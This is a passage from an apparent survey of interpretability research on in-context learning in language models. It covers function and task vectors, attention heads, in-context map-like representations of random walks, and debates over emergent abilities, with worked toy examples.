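A task vector might only make typical answers more likely. The country–capital vector, translated into tokens, gives "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris". Todd and colleagues tested this explanation with substitute vectors that favoured the same 100 top tokens in the same proportions. The substitute for antonyms produced the right answer for only 4.8% of words, so the original antonym vector must contain more than a list of likely answers. The substitute for capitals gave the right capital for 58.1% of countries, so a general push towards capitals may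 account for much of the original vector's effect.

In either case, the capitals still come from the weights. The models could already do most of the tasks in these experiments, so the vectors are better evidence of recognising a task than of learning a new one.

Some tasks also have parts that researchers can add and subtract. Given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", a model might copy the first item, copy the last item or name the capital of the first. Todd and colleagues combined the three vectors:

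capital of last = copy last + capital of first − copy first

The summed vector made GPT-J name the capital of the last country 60% of the time, compared with 32% when the model was given ten examples of that task. The same method reached 7% for antonyms and 6% for French translation, both well below the accuracy with examples. The choice of item and the operation applied to it therefore behave like separate directions for only some tasks.

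### How the examples add up

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, studied how a model builds a function vector from the separate examples. They restricted attention so that the last position could read only one example and the query, and extracted the vector v₁ for the first example, v₂ for the second, and so on. The vector v for the full prompt was close to a weighted sum of these parts:

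v ≈ c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₙvₙ

The researchers fitted one set of coefficients c to a whole batch of prompts. They compared the resulting sum with the real vector by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average similarity was at least 0.925. When they inserted the sum into runs without examples, it had most of the effect of the real vector.

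A model can give more weight to examples that identify the task clearly. In a prompt about the past tense, "go → went" is clear, but "cut → cut" could also mean "copy the word". Wang and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B three clear examples and seven ambiguous ones. When they blocked attention between examples, the clear ones received 32% of the attention that the function-vector heads gave to the examples, about an equal share per example. In the normal model, where later examples can attend to earlier ones, the clear examples received 61%. Based on further experiments, they attributed most of the resulting improvement in the function vector to this change in attention, rather than to changes in the content that the heads copied.

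This preference fits the Bayesian account, in which an example has more influence if it helps tell the possible tasks apart. It fits less well with the simple gradient-descent construction, where attention depends on how closely an example's input matches the new input. On tasks without ambiguous examples, the heads mainly favoured the most recent examples, which may help explain why the order of examples matters.

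### Tasks that one vector cannot hold

In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) propose that an inserted task vector works like a single example blended from all the examples in the prompt. They derived this for simplified transformers that have no softmax and solve tasks by gradient descent. Their proposal implies that a single task vector cannot represent some tasks.

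From one example with input vector x and output vector y, a gradient step starting from zero builds a matrix proportional to

W = y xᵀ

The entry in row i and column j is yᵢxⱼ, so every row is a multiple of x and the matrix has rank 1. Suppose (1, 0) stands for lower case and (0, 1) for upper case. A matrix with the rows (0, 0) and (1, 0), which has rank 1, can turn lower case into upper case. But a matrix of rank 1 cannot swap the case, so that "a" becomes "A" and "B" becomes "b", because this needs the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Neither row is a multiple of the other, so that matrix has rank 2.

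An equal blend of the two kinds of example has (½, ½) as both its input and its output. The resulting matrix has ¼ in every entry and turns (1, 0) into (¼, ¼), which favours neither case.

Llama-7B did much the same. With a task vector and no examples, it converted lower case to upper case 91% of the time and upper to lower 99% of the time. On the swap, it still produced the right letter but often in the wrong case, and its accuracy was 55%. With ten examples in the context, it got all three tasks right every time.

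A matrix of rank 1 can swap two vectors only if they are equal or exact opposites. For instance, the matrix with rows (−1, 0) and (0, 0) turns (1, 0) into (−1, 0) and back. Dong and colleagues therefore expected copying and antonyms to be exceptions, and the task vector worked fairly well for both, scoring 98% on copying letters and 73% on antonyms (83% with examples). The prediction for antonyms also assumes that words like *happy* and *sad* have roughly opposite vectors in the relevant part of activation space.

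The derivation may not apply to a real language model, whose later layers are not linear, but its specific prediction was correct. Llama-7B's perfect score with examples also shows that it uses more than the one vector at the last arrow. When Dong and colleagues inserted a separate task vector at every arrow of a four-example prompt, Llama-13B's accuracy on various kinds of swaps was 72.5%, compared with 70.4% for one vector at the last arrow and 67.2% for the examples alone.

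### Which heads matter

Inserting a vector doesn't show that the model relies on it in an ordinary run, so researchers also removed the heads that produce function vectors. These experiments are relevant to *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), which argued that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, not only in literal copying.

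In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They replaced the output of selected heads with its average and measured how well the models still did tasks when given ten examples. Removing function-vector heads reduced performance more than removing induction heads, and the difference grew with model size.

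Removing induction heads also seemed to do some harm at first, but a few of them are also function-vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt spared the top 2% of function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion weights did about as little harm as removing random heads. When they spared the top induction heads instead, removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy considerably. The models therefore depend on function-vector heads when they learn from examples in the ordinary way.

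We would expect some of this difference from the definitions alone, because researchers identify function-vector heads by whether they help with tasks of this kind, but identify induction heads by how they attend to repeated random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this effect by selecting the heads on 26 tasks and testing them on 19 others.

The conflict with the 2022 paper is largely about what to measure. Olsson and colleagues defined in-context learning as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By that measure, removing induction heads did more harm than removing function-vector heads in all but the smallest models. Long texts contain many repeated names and phrases, so a model that copies well predicts later tokens better, whether or not it can work out a task from examples.

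Induction heads could still be necessary earlier in training. In the Pythia models, they appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads appeared after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier on, but no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that copying helps a model learn the more complex mechanism that later replaces it.

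Sahin, Feucht and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by discouraging copying during training. They trained a model with a billion weights on ordinary text but ignored its errors on any token that an induction circuit could predict. In "Mira Voss met Mira Voss", for example, they ignored errors on the second "Voss" but not on the second "Mira". This method, called HAPAX, excluded 31.7% of the tokens from the training penalty.

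The HAPAX model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than that of a model with normal training. Only one of its heads ever strongly showed the attention pattern of an induction head, compared with 12 of 128 in the normal model. It still learned abstractive tasks, such as naming capitals, whose answers can't be copied from the prompt. Both models developed this ability at about the same time.

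On some of these tasks, the right answer can appear by chance in one of the examples, so a model can get it by copying. When Sahin and colleagues excluded such prompts, the HAPAX model did better on 26 of the 28 tasks where the two models clearly differed. The HAPAX model also formed function-vector heads, which mattered for its performance. This kind of in-context learning therefore doesn't require strong copying or the sudden appearance of induction heads. Some weak copying remained, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could learn this way without any copying.

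### The same task in another format

If a function vector holds an abstract idea of a task, it should be much the same however the model learns what the task is. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, compared examples with short instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". They extracted function vectors from both. To score heads for the instructions, they used unrelated text in place of the shuffled examples. The instruction vectors also worked, and in the best models they raised accuracy on prompts without examples or instructions from below 20% to above 50%.

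The two kinds of prompt relied on mostly different heads. Of the 20 highest-scoring heads for each, the two kinds had seven in common in the Llama 3.2 models with 3 billion weights and four in the Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either one, which suggests they contain different information. But adding the same vector twice sometimes helped about as much, so part of the benefit may come from making a larger change to the activations. Davidson and colleagues also note that a common representation could exist somewhere their method doesn't cover.

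Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, varied the format of the examples, using open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, or multiple-choice questions. They tested seven relations, such as antonyms and plurals, in four Llama and Qwen models. For the same relation, function vectors from open-ended questions were nearly perpendicular to those from multiple-choice questions.

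Nearly perpendicular vectors can still share a component. The toy vectors (1, 5, 0) and (1, 0, 5) have the same first number, which could stand for "antonym", but their cosine similarity is only 1/26, or about 0.04, because the numbers that stand for the format are much larger. Patching between formats also identified the same function-vector heads, so the difference lies in what these heads output. We need to look at the vectors' effects to find out whether this difference matters.

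Opiełka and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B a prompt that mixed antonyms with French translations and ended with the word "salty". Without intervention, the model assigned a probability of 49% to the start of the French translation and 2% to the antonym "sweet". Adding a function vector from English antonym examples raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. A vector from French examples raised the probability of the beginnings of French antonyms, and one from multiple-choice examples mainly raised that of an opening bracket, by 53 points. The vectors therefore carried the format of the examples as well as the task. Todd and colleagues had found that function vectors still worked when they changed the labels and punctuation around the examples, but those changes are much smaller than a switch to multiple choice.

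The same models also have representations that depend less on format. Opiełka and colleagues looked for heads that gave similar outputs for prompts showing the same relation in different formats, then summed those outputs into what they call concept vectors. In all four models, none of the five best concept-vector heads were among the five best function-vector heads. A concept vector for antonyms raised "sweet" by 49 points when built from English examples, 54 from French ones and 35 from multiple-choice ones.

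Concept vectors had smaller effects overall. They could strengthen an idea that the prompt had already introduced, but unlike function vectors, they could not start a task when the prompt contained no examples of the relation. The activations that represent "antonym" most abstractly are therefore largely separate from those that make the model produce antonyms.

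## When activations take the shape of the data: mechanism or by-product

A language model may also represent a map without using it. When a model reads a long random walk through a grid of words, its activations for those words come to form the same grid, although the text never describes one. Some researchers concluded that this map enables the model to continue the walk. Others think that the model continues the walk by copying and that the map is a by-product.

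### A grid of words in activation space

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), placed 16 unrelated words, such as *apple*, *bird*, *sand* and *math*, at random on a 4×4 grid. A program moved repeatedly from one word to a random neighbour above, below, left or right and recorded each word it reached, producing lists like "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera". Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, had to predict the next word in such a list. Any neighbour of the last word is correct, so accuracy is the total probability the model gives to those neighbours. A word has three neighbours on average, so random guessing would score 3/16, or about 19%. After about 1,000 words, the model's accuracy was about 90%.

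To look for the grid inside the model, the researchers averaged each word's activation vectors over the last 50 positions. This gave 16 points in a space of 4,096 dimensions. They used principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of points is most spread out, and plotted the points along the first two. As the walk got longer, neighbours on the grid moved next to each other in the plot, until the plot looked like a 4×4 grid with slightly squashed edges. When the researchers arranged the words in a ring instead, the plot showed a ring.

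They also measured the fit with the Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between neighbours:

E = Σ A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖²

Here h_i is the average vector of word i, and A_ij is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar vectors. It would also be low if all vectors shrank or became identical, so some researchers divide it by the sum of the squared distances between all pairs.

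The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues inferred an "emergent re-organization of representations that allows the model to perform well" on the task. By "emergent" they mean that the map appears with more context, not that it appears only in larger models. They suggested that the model runs a hidden process that minimises the energy, and they proved that vectors produced by such a process would show the graph in their first principal components. The proof connects the plot with the energy, but it doesn't show that the model uses either to predict the next word.

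They considered copying as an alternative. They assumed that a copying model is always right about a word it has met before and always wrong about a new one. If all n words are equally likely at each step, the probability of having met a given word within l steps is

1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l

For a grid of 25 words, this reaches 87% after 50 steps. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy instead rose slowly and then faster, and the curves still didn't match when the researchers required two earlier occurrences. The mismatch rules out a perfect copier, but a real circuit could copy unreliably at first and improve as the same pairs of words recur.

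### Removing the copying circuit

Arditi (2026) reproduced the main results in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, a post on the ICLR Blogposts site, and proposed that induction circuits do the task by copying the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. Consecutive words in the walk are always neighbours on the grid, so every copied word is a valid answer and the circuit doesn't need a map of the grid.

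Arditi ranked the model's 1,024 attention heads by how strongly they behaved like induction heads on repeated random text, and separately by how strongly they behaved like previous-token heads. Arditi then set the output of the top heads to zero and ran the model on 16 walks of 1,400 words.

| Heads removed | Accuracy | Grid in the activations |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | Yes |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | Not reported |
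| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | Yes |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | No |

Removing just a few heads greatly reduced accuracy, to about 0.60 without the top four induction heads and below 0.60 without the top two previous-token heads. Setting outputs to zero can disrupt a model in other ways, but the comparison with random heads shows that this effect was small here.

Removing the induction heads left the map in place but cut accuracy by more than half, so the map alone isn't enough for the task. No condition produced a model that did the task well without the map. Removing the previous-token heads destroyed both the map and the accuracy, as both accounts predict. Accuracy would fall if the model needs the map, but it would also fall if the model only copies, because the induction circuit has lost its first step. The ablations therefore show that the circuit matters,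 but not whether the map does.

### How mixing neighbours produces a map

If the model doesn't build the map in order to use it, something else has to explain why the map is there. Arditi's explanation is that previous-token heads copy information about the preceding word into the vector of the current one, and in a random walk the preceding word is always a neighbour. Averaged over many occurrences, the vector of word i becomes the word's own vector plus the average of its neighbours' vectors:

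new vector of i = e_i + (1 / number of neighbours) · Σ e_j

Take four words on a line, A–B–C–D, and give them vectors a, b, c and d that have length 1 and are all perpendicular to one another. The squared distance between any two is 1 + 1 = 2, so these vectors contain no trace of the line. After mixing, they are

A: a + b

B: b + ½a + ½c

C: c + ½b + ½d

D: d + c

A minus B is now ½a − ½c, so their squared distance is ¼ + ¼ = 0.5. A minus D is a + b − c − d, so their squared distance is 4.

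| Pair | Steps apart | Squared distance before | Squared distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and C–D | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| B–C | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A–C and B–D | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| A–D | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The distances now increase with the number of steps. The first principal component would be the direction a + b − c − d, which accounts for 91% of the spread. The words lie along it in the right order, at 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1. The gaps at the ends are smaller than the middle gap, much like the squashed edges of the grid in Llama-3.1-8B.

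The Dirichlet energy also falls, from 6 to 2 if we count each pair of neighbours once. As a share of all the squared distances, it falls from 6/12 (0.5) to 2/11 (about 0.18). A single round of averaging is enough to lower the energy, so a falling energy is weak evidence that the model searches for the structure of the graph.

Arditi did the same with 16 random vectors of 4,096 numbers each. They had no structure before mixing but formed a clear 4×4 grid after one step. The real model's activations also fit this explanation. For example, the vectors for *math* directly after *plane* tended to lie between the averages for the two words.

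Real attention heads, however, multiply the preceding vector by matrices that keep only part of its information, rather than adding the whole vector. Arditi also points out that previous-token heads work from the start of the text, whereas the grid becomes clear only after many words. Averaging over more occurrences can't fully explain this delay, because Park and colleagues never averaged over more than the last 50 positions.

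Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025), in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, offer a mathematical theory that may explain it. (Yang and Tanaka also worked on the original study.) They assume that each layer's attention is a mixture of four kinds: to the same word, to its neighbours, to all words equally, and to the first token. In Llama-3.1-8B, these accounted for over 70% of the attention. Under this assumption, they prove that as the context grows, a word's vectors settle on a value that depends only on the word, not on its position in the text. Averaging in each successive layer then shifts these values towards the shape of the graph.

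The line of four words shows why repeated averaging favours patterns that follow the graph. Suppose a property has the values 1, −1, 1 and −1 along the line. Each word's neighbours have the opposite value on average, so one round of mixing turns all four values into 0. The values 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1, which change gradually along the line, become 1.5, 0.75, −0.75 and −1.5. After several layers, the gradual patterns dominate. Much of the words' ordinary meaning fades because it is unrelated to their places on the grid.

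According to this theory, averaging lowers the energy without the model minimising anything. Yang, Tanaka and Hu point out that the energy never reaches zero, although identical vectors would make it zero. They take the attention pattern as given and don't explain how training produces it. Their theory helps explain where the map comes from, but later layers could still use it.

### Moving and removing the map

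Park and colleagues tested this directly in an experiment they describe as preliminary. They took the activation vector of the last word in the walk and replaced its coordinates along the first few principal components with those of a different word. They checked whether the model's top prediction was a neighbour of that other word. When they replaced three coordinates, the prediction was a neighbour in 68% of cases on the grid and 77% on the ring, compared with 17% and 20% with no change. A random change made little difference.

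Later layers therefore use these directions, but a position on the map also identifies a word. If moving *apple* to the position of *sand* makes later layers treat it as *sand*, an induction head will look up what followed *sand* before. The model will then output a neighbour of *sand* without using distances on the map.

Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, removed the map instead of moving it. Ransome kept the words and their places fixed and found three directions that captured 93% of the variation among the map directions from ten walks. Erasing these three directions from the activations lowered accuracy from 89.4% to 69.5%, while erasing three random directions left it at 89.7%.

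This shows that the erased directions contribute to the predictions, but the control is weak. Three random directions out of 4,096 contain on average less than a thousandth of the variation in the activations, while the map's directions are among those that best distinguish the 16 words. Erasing the map's directions could make it harder for the model to identify the current word, and therefore to copy accurately. A better control would erase three directions that distinguish the words equally well but don't reflect the words' places on the grid.

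Ransome also removed 32 "copy heads", which lowered accuracy to 28%, and then erased the three directions as well, which lowered it to 20%, almost the level of guessing. Ransome concludes that the map is a significant part of how these heads help with the task. Judging by the accuracy figures, the copy heads appear to be Arditi's previous-token heads. If so, removing them should have left little of the map, and the further drop suggests that the erased directions also carried something else, such as the identity of the words. Ransome also misdescribes the earlier post, saying that removing induction heads destroyed both accuracy and geometry, when the grid survived in Arditi's results.

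Ransome also found that when the same words had different places on the grid, the map lay in almost unrelated directions of activation space. This supports the mixing account, which predicts that the directions change with the order of the words. For the order A–B–C–D, the main direction is a + b − c − d. For A–C–B–D, it is a + c − b − d, which is perpendicular to the first.

### Two graphs in one text

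Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that Llama-3.1-8B both copies and infers the structure of the graph. They gave it texts that switched between walks on a 4×4 grid and on a ring of 16 words, in stretches of 100 words. In one version, both graphs used the same words. When each graph supplied half of the text, the grid and the ring appeared along perpendicular sets of principal components. Kowalyshyn and colleagues reason that a circuit that only collects local transitions would blend the two graphs into one representation.

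But a blend can still contain two separate maps. Suppose that one graph connects A with B and C with D, while the other connects A with C and B with D. If both are equally common, mixing gives

A: a + ½b + ½c

B: b + ½a + ½d

C: c + ½a + ½d

D: d + ½b + ½c

A and B lie together on one side along the direction a + b − c − d, with C and D on the other, as in the first graph. A and C lie together along the perpendicular direction a − b + c − d, and so do B and D, as in the second. All four words are at zero along a − b − c + d, which would pair A with D. Averaging over neighbours has produced exactly the two graphs from the text, in perpendicular directions. Larger graphs won't separate this neatly, but two perpendicular maps aren't evidence against a purely local process.

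The study's own measure of fit doesn't help either. Kowalyshyn and colleagues used a version of the Dirichlet energy that adjusts for the number of neighbours, where a lower value again means a better fit. As the plots came to look more like a ring, the energy rose from 0.785 with little context to 0.828 with 1,400 words. They present this as the geometry and the behaviour changing together, but a rise in energy means a worse fit. The increase is also smaller than the reported uncertainty of 0.076, so it may be noise. Both values do indicate some structure, since 16 perpendicular vectors of equal length would score about 1.07 on a ring.

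Their behavioural argument is that the model needed more context for the grid than for the ring. The grid takes 96 bits to describe (24 connections at 4 bits each) and the ring takes 64, so they interpret the delay as a preference for simpler structures. They expect a copying circuit to treat both graphs alike. But we would expect a copying circuit to learn the ring faster too, because each word has only two possible successors on the ring and up to four on the grid, so each pair of words appears more often on the ring.

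They also tested causation by pairing grid walks with ring walks that ended on the same word, then copying the activation vector at the last position from the grid run into the ring run. On the usual scale, where 1 means complete transfer, the preference for grid neighbours over ring neighbours shifted by 0.598 at layer 16, 0.860 at layer 26 and 0.987 at layer 30 of 32. By the last layers, though, this vector contains most of the finished prediction, so copying it transfers the answer regardless of how the model computed it.

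To rule out copied transitions, the researchers looked separately at grid neighbours that had never occurred next to the last word in the ring text. From layer 26 on, the patch also favoured these words. However, the patched vector came from the grid text, which took 1,400 steps on a grid with only 24 connections and so almost certainly included the relevant pair. An induction circuit could have copied the answer from that text before the researchers moved the vector.

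Steering gives stronger evidence. The study averaged the difference between grid and ring activations over 1,000 contexts of each kind, then added five times this difference to the activations in new ring runs. This recovered 0.449 of the contrast between the two graphs. Random vectors of the same length recovered 0.019, and vectors computed with shuffled labels recovered about zero. A single direction that works in many contexts is hard to explain as the replay of particular pairs. However, the direction had much less effect on predictions for specific pairs missing from the context. It also represents the difference between two kinds of text, whereas the map represents where each word lies within one text. The experiment shows that the model has a usable signal for "grid rather than ring", but not that this signal is connected to the map. The study's conclusion that two mechanisms work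 side by side may be right, but only the steering result favours it over copying alone.

### Using the map for a new task

In all these experiments, the model has to give a neighbour of the current word, which it can do by copying. Tasks it can't solve by copying are a better test of whether it has a map it can use. Lepori and colleagues, whose terms "inert" and "deployable" came up earlier, gave such tasks to three Gemma 3 models and to OLMo 2 13B.

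They began with a small change to the original task. In one version, the model continued the walk. In the other, the walk was in the user's message and the model had to name the next word in its reply, so a few formatting tokens separated the walk from the answer. The models reliably named a neighbour in the first version but struggled in the second, even with longer walks. The activations reflected the graph about equally well in both. This fits the copying account, because an induction head looks up the current token, and in the second version that token is a formatting marker instead of a word from the walk.

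In the second task, the models read the walk and then pairs of words that illustrated a move, such as "two steps down", without describing it. They then had to apply the same move to a new word. Words two steps apart never follow each other in the walk, so copying a pair from the walk can't give the answer.

On the 4×4 grid, the models scored about 40% for both one step and two steps, only slightly better than shortcuts that would score 33.3%. The shortcut for one step is to name a random neighbour from the walk, and for two steps it is to guess by elimination. The two-step rule pairs the eight words in the upper half of the grid with the eight in the lower half. Six examples use twelve words and the question uses a thirteenth, so the answer must be one of the remaining three.

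When the prompt stated every word's coordinates, accuracy was much higher, with some models scoring above 75% on the same grid, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. The map was also less clear in the activations of the example words than in those of the walk, so it seems not to have carried over to where it was needed.

Lepori and colleagues then tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which write out their reasoning before they answer. After walks of 1,500 steps, some of these models did fairly well when the words lay on a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. When the prompt included the coordinates, both Gemini models got nearly everything right. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they often but not always mentioned a grid of the right size. These results don't show whether the models had a map in their activations, which outside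 researchers cannot read. The models tested were also the leading ones of 2025, and current ones may do better.

A failure on a new task doesn't prove that the map is idle in the original one. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, found that the context makes a difference even in the new task. Before the two-step question, they gave the models up to 32 solved demonstrations, each with its own walk, example pairs and answer. Each demonstration placed the words differently, so the model could not copy an answer from one to another. Accuracy rose in all nine models they tested, from seven families. (Lepori and colleagues had tried three demonstrations with the words always in the same places, and the models still did poorly.)

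In the Qwen3 models that Matsutani and colleagues examined most closely, the demonstrations moved the map to different directions in activation space and made the model's predictions depend on it more. They didn't make the map clearer, as the Dirichlet energy hardly changed, and neither did the accuracy of probes that read out which words were neighbours. To test how much the predictions depended on the map, the researchers erased the directions from which a probe could read the graph, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this 20 times. They compared the damage with that from erasing random directions, adjusted so that both interventions changed the activations by the same amount. The extra damage from erasing the graph was greater with demonstrations than without.

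Matching the size of the change makes this a better control than Ransome's, and the result is the best evidence so far that a language model can make some use of such a map. But Matsutani and colleagues acknowledge that random directions don't control for the loss of other useful information, and the erased directions may again help to identify words. They also note that part of the improvement came from shortcuts such as elimination.

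Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, tested whether a model learns more about the graph than the pairs it has seen. In their version, each place on a hidden 4×4 grid had four words with related meanings, and the walk showed one of the four at random. They kept certain pairs of words from neighbouring places out of the text. After one word of such a pair, Gemma 2 27B still favoured the other over words from places further away, though less strongly than it favoured words it had seen in that position.

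Copying by meaning could explain this result, though copying exact pairs can't. The four words at each place belonged to one category, such as animals or food. If foods have often followed animals in the text, a circuit that matches similar words can predict a food after an animal even if that exact pair is new. Assigning unrelated words to each place would remove this explanation. Hosseini and colleagues also didn't intervene on the activations, so their experiment cannot show whether the predictions depend on the map.

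### An experiment that could settle it

The evidence so far suggests that the model continues the walk mainly by copying, that the map arises as a by-product, and that demonstrations can lead the model to make some use of it. To test this, researchers need to change the map without damaging the copying circuit or the information that identifies each word.

Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, manipulated geometry in a different task. Their models learned from rewards whether to answer "left" or "right" to each of four invented words, and occasionally all the correct answers reversed without warning. A model that infers the reversal can change its other answers after a single mistake, while one that learns each word separately has to get each word wrong first. When Zeng and Wang trained the activations of higher layers towards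 a more regular arrangement, sessions with this kind of inference became 2.7 times as common. However, the training may have improved more than the geometry.

On the grid, researchers could remove the map without any training. In the line A–B–C–D, an occurrence of B has the vector b + a if it follows A and b + c if it follows C. The average, b + ½a + ½c, gives B its place on the map. If researchers subtract ½a + ½c from every occurrence, the two vectors become b + ½a − ½c and b − ½a + ½c. Their average is b, so the map is gone. But the two vectors differ by as much as before, so an induction head could still detect which word preceded each occurrence. In a real model, researchers would need to repeat the subtraction in every layer, because later heads could rebuild the map. If accuracy stayed near 0.9, the map would be a by-product in this task. If accuracy collapsed, but equally large changes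 that left the map intact did not reduce it, Park and colleagues' explanation would be right.

A second experiment could test whether demonstrations lead the model to use the map. Researchers could swap the positions of *sand* and *rock* on the map, use probes to check that the model still identifies both words, and ask a two-step question whose answer was *sand* before the swap. A model that reads the answer from the map should now answer *rock*, while one that relies on copying or elimination should answer as it did before.

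## What it means for an ability to be untrained

Nobody trained Llama-3.1-8B to arrange the words of a random walk into a grid, yet its activations took that shape. People say much the same of whole abilities, such as arithmetic or programming, and often take it as a sign that something new has formed inside the model. But "nobody trained it to do that" can mean at least four things:

- The training objective doesn't name the ability.
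- The training data contain no examples of it.
- The developers didn't intend it.
- Researchers could not have predicted it from smaller models.

An ability can be untrained in one of these senses and trained in another. GPT-3's training objective rewards accurate prediction of the next token and doesn't specify translation. But web text contains translated sentences, and a model that can translate predicts them better, so training did favour the ability. The objective specifies almost none of a language model's abilities, including grammar, so an ability's absence from it tells us little about whether training favoured that ability.

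All four senses of "untrained" concern where an ability came from or what people expected, not what happens in the model's activations. Knowing that an ability is untrained in one of these senses can still rule out some explanations. For example, a model cannot have memorised answers that its training data never contained, although it may have copied them from its context.

### Python for a model from 1930

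It is hard to show that something is absent from a large collection of web text. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford made this easier by training a model, talkie, only on English text from before 1931. According to Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026), talkie has 13 billion weights, and its 260 billion training tokens came from books, newspapers, patents, case law and similar sources. The programming language Python appeared about 60 years after the cutoff for this text.

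*Introducing talkie* describes a Python test for models of this kind. Each model had randomly chosen Python functions in its context as examples and 100 attempts at each problem. In one case, the model was given a function that encodes text by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it correctly wrote the decoding function. Its answer repeats the encoder's code with a plus sign changed to a minus sign.

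Copying explains almost all of that answer, but not the changed sign. The old books could have taught the model that subtraction undoes addition, and the context supplied the syntax. The model therefore probably combined Python, which was absent from its training data, with ideas that were already there. One success in 100 attempts is also a lenient standard, because a model could meet it by trying small variations on the code in its context. The result also depends on keeping later text out of the training data, which *Introducing talkie* acknowledges is a persistent problem. For comparison, talkie-lm, the project's own page, offers a modern counterpart with the same architecture and the same amount of training computation.

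### Abilities that smaller models lack

The idea that abilities can appear unpredictably as models grow comes mainly from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). The paper gave the usual definition of an emergent ability, which is one that larger models have and smaller ones lack. It also collected dozens of cases in which performance stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose well above it.

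Arithmetic is the best-known case. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reports that a model with 6 billion weights got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Part of the jump from 8% to 80% comes from the choice of sizes, since the largest model is more than 13 times as large as the second. Even so, accuracy rose by about 6 percentage points per doubling in size between the first two models and about 19 between the last two.

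Another case shows that researchers can misjudge a failure. In the Word in Context test, a model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example, and Brown and colleagues suspected that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, also a next-token predictor but with 540 billion weights, later succeeded without the redesign they had proposed.

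Wei and colleagues say that these tasks are "not explicitly included in pre-training". That is a claim about the data, and it doesn't follow from a sudden jump in performance as models grow. Worked sums are common on the web, so GPT-3's training data may have included addition even if its ability to add was unpredictable. Wei and colleagues also caution that the model size at which an ability appears isn't fixed, because better data can lower it.

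### How all-or-nothing scoring creates a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, reply that many of these jumps are artefacts of all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a partly correct answer. If a model gets each token right with probability p, then for answers of L tokens

accuracy ≈ p^L

The formula treats errors on different tokens as independent. They aren't, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but the approximation reproduces the published curves fairly well. For answers of ten tokens it gives:

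| Accuracy per token | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

A model whose per-token accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.99 makes about two fewer mistakes per answer, but its score rises from 11% to 90%. Small models can seem to have no ability at all, because a model that gets one answer in a thousand right will usually score zero on a test with a hundred questions.

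Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with size. When they kept scoring whole answers but added many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scores, exact match and multiple choice. The researchers also created an apparent jump in image networks by choosing a strict enough score.

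Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, a research institute, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". This is largely convincing for the arithmetic results, but a smooth curve does not show that an ability is unreal. A model that gets 90% of ten-token answers right can do something that a model at 11% can't do reliably, and a sum with one wrong digit is no use to someone who needs the correct answer. The curve also doesn't identify the process behind the answers. Accuracy per digit could rise smoothly because a model carries digits more reliably, or because it has stored more sums.

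Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. They found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss (the average penalty on the tokens of the right answer) improved even in small models whose accuracy stayed near chance. But they noted that strict scoring of long answers can't explain jumps on multiple-choice tests, and that they couldn't use the smooth improvement in loss to predict when accuracy would rise.

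### Thresholds in training loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by their training loss instead of their size. They trained more than 30 models with up to 32 billion weights on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 sets of questions. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whether they were small with a lot of training or large with less.

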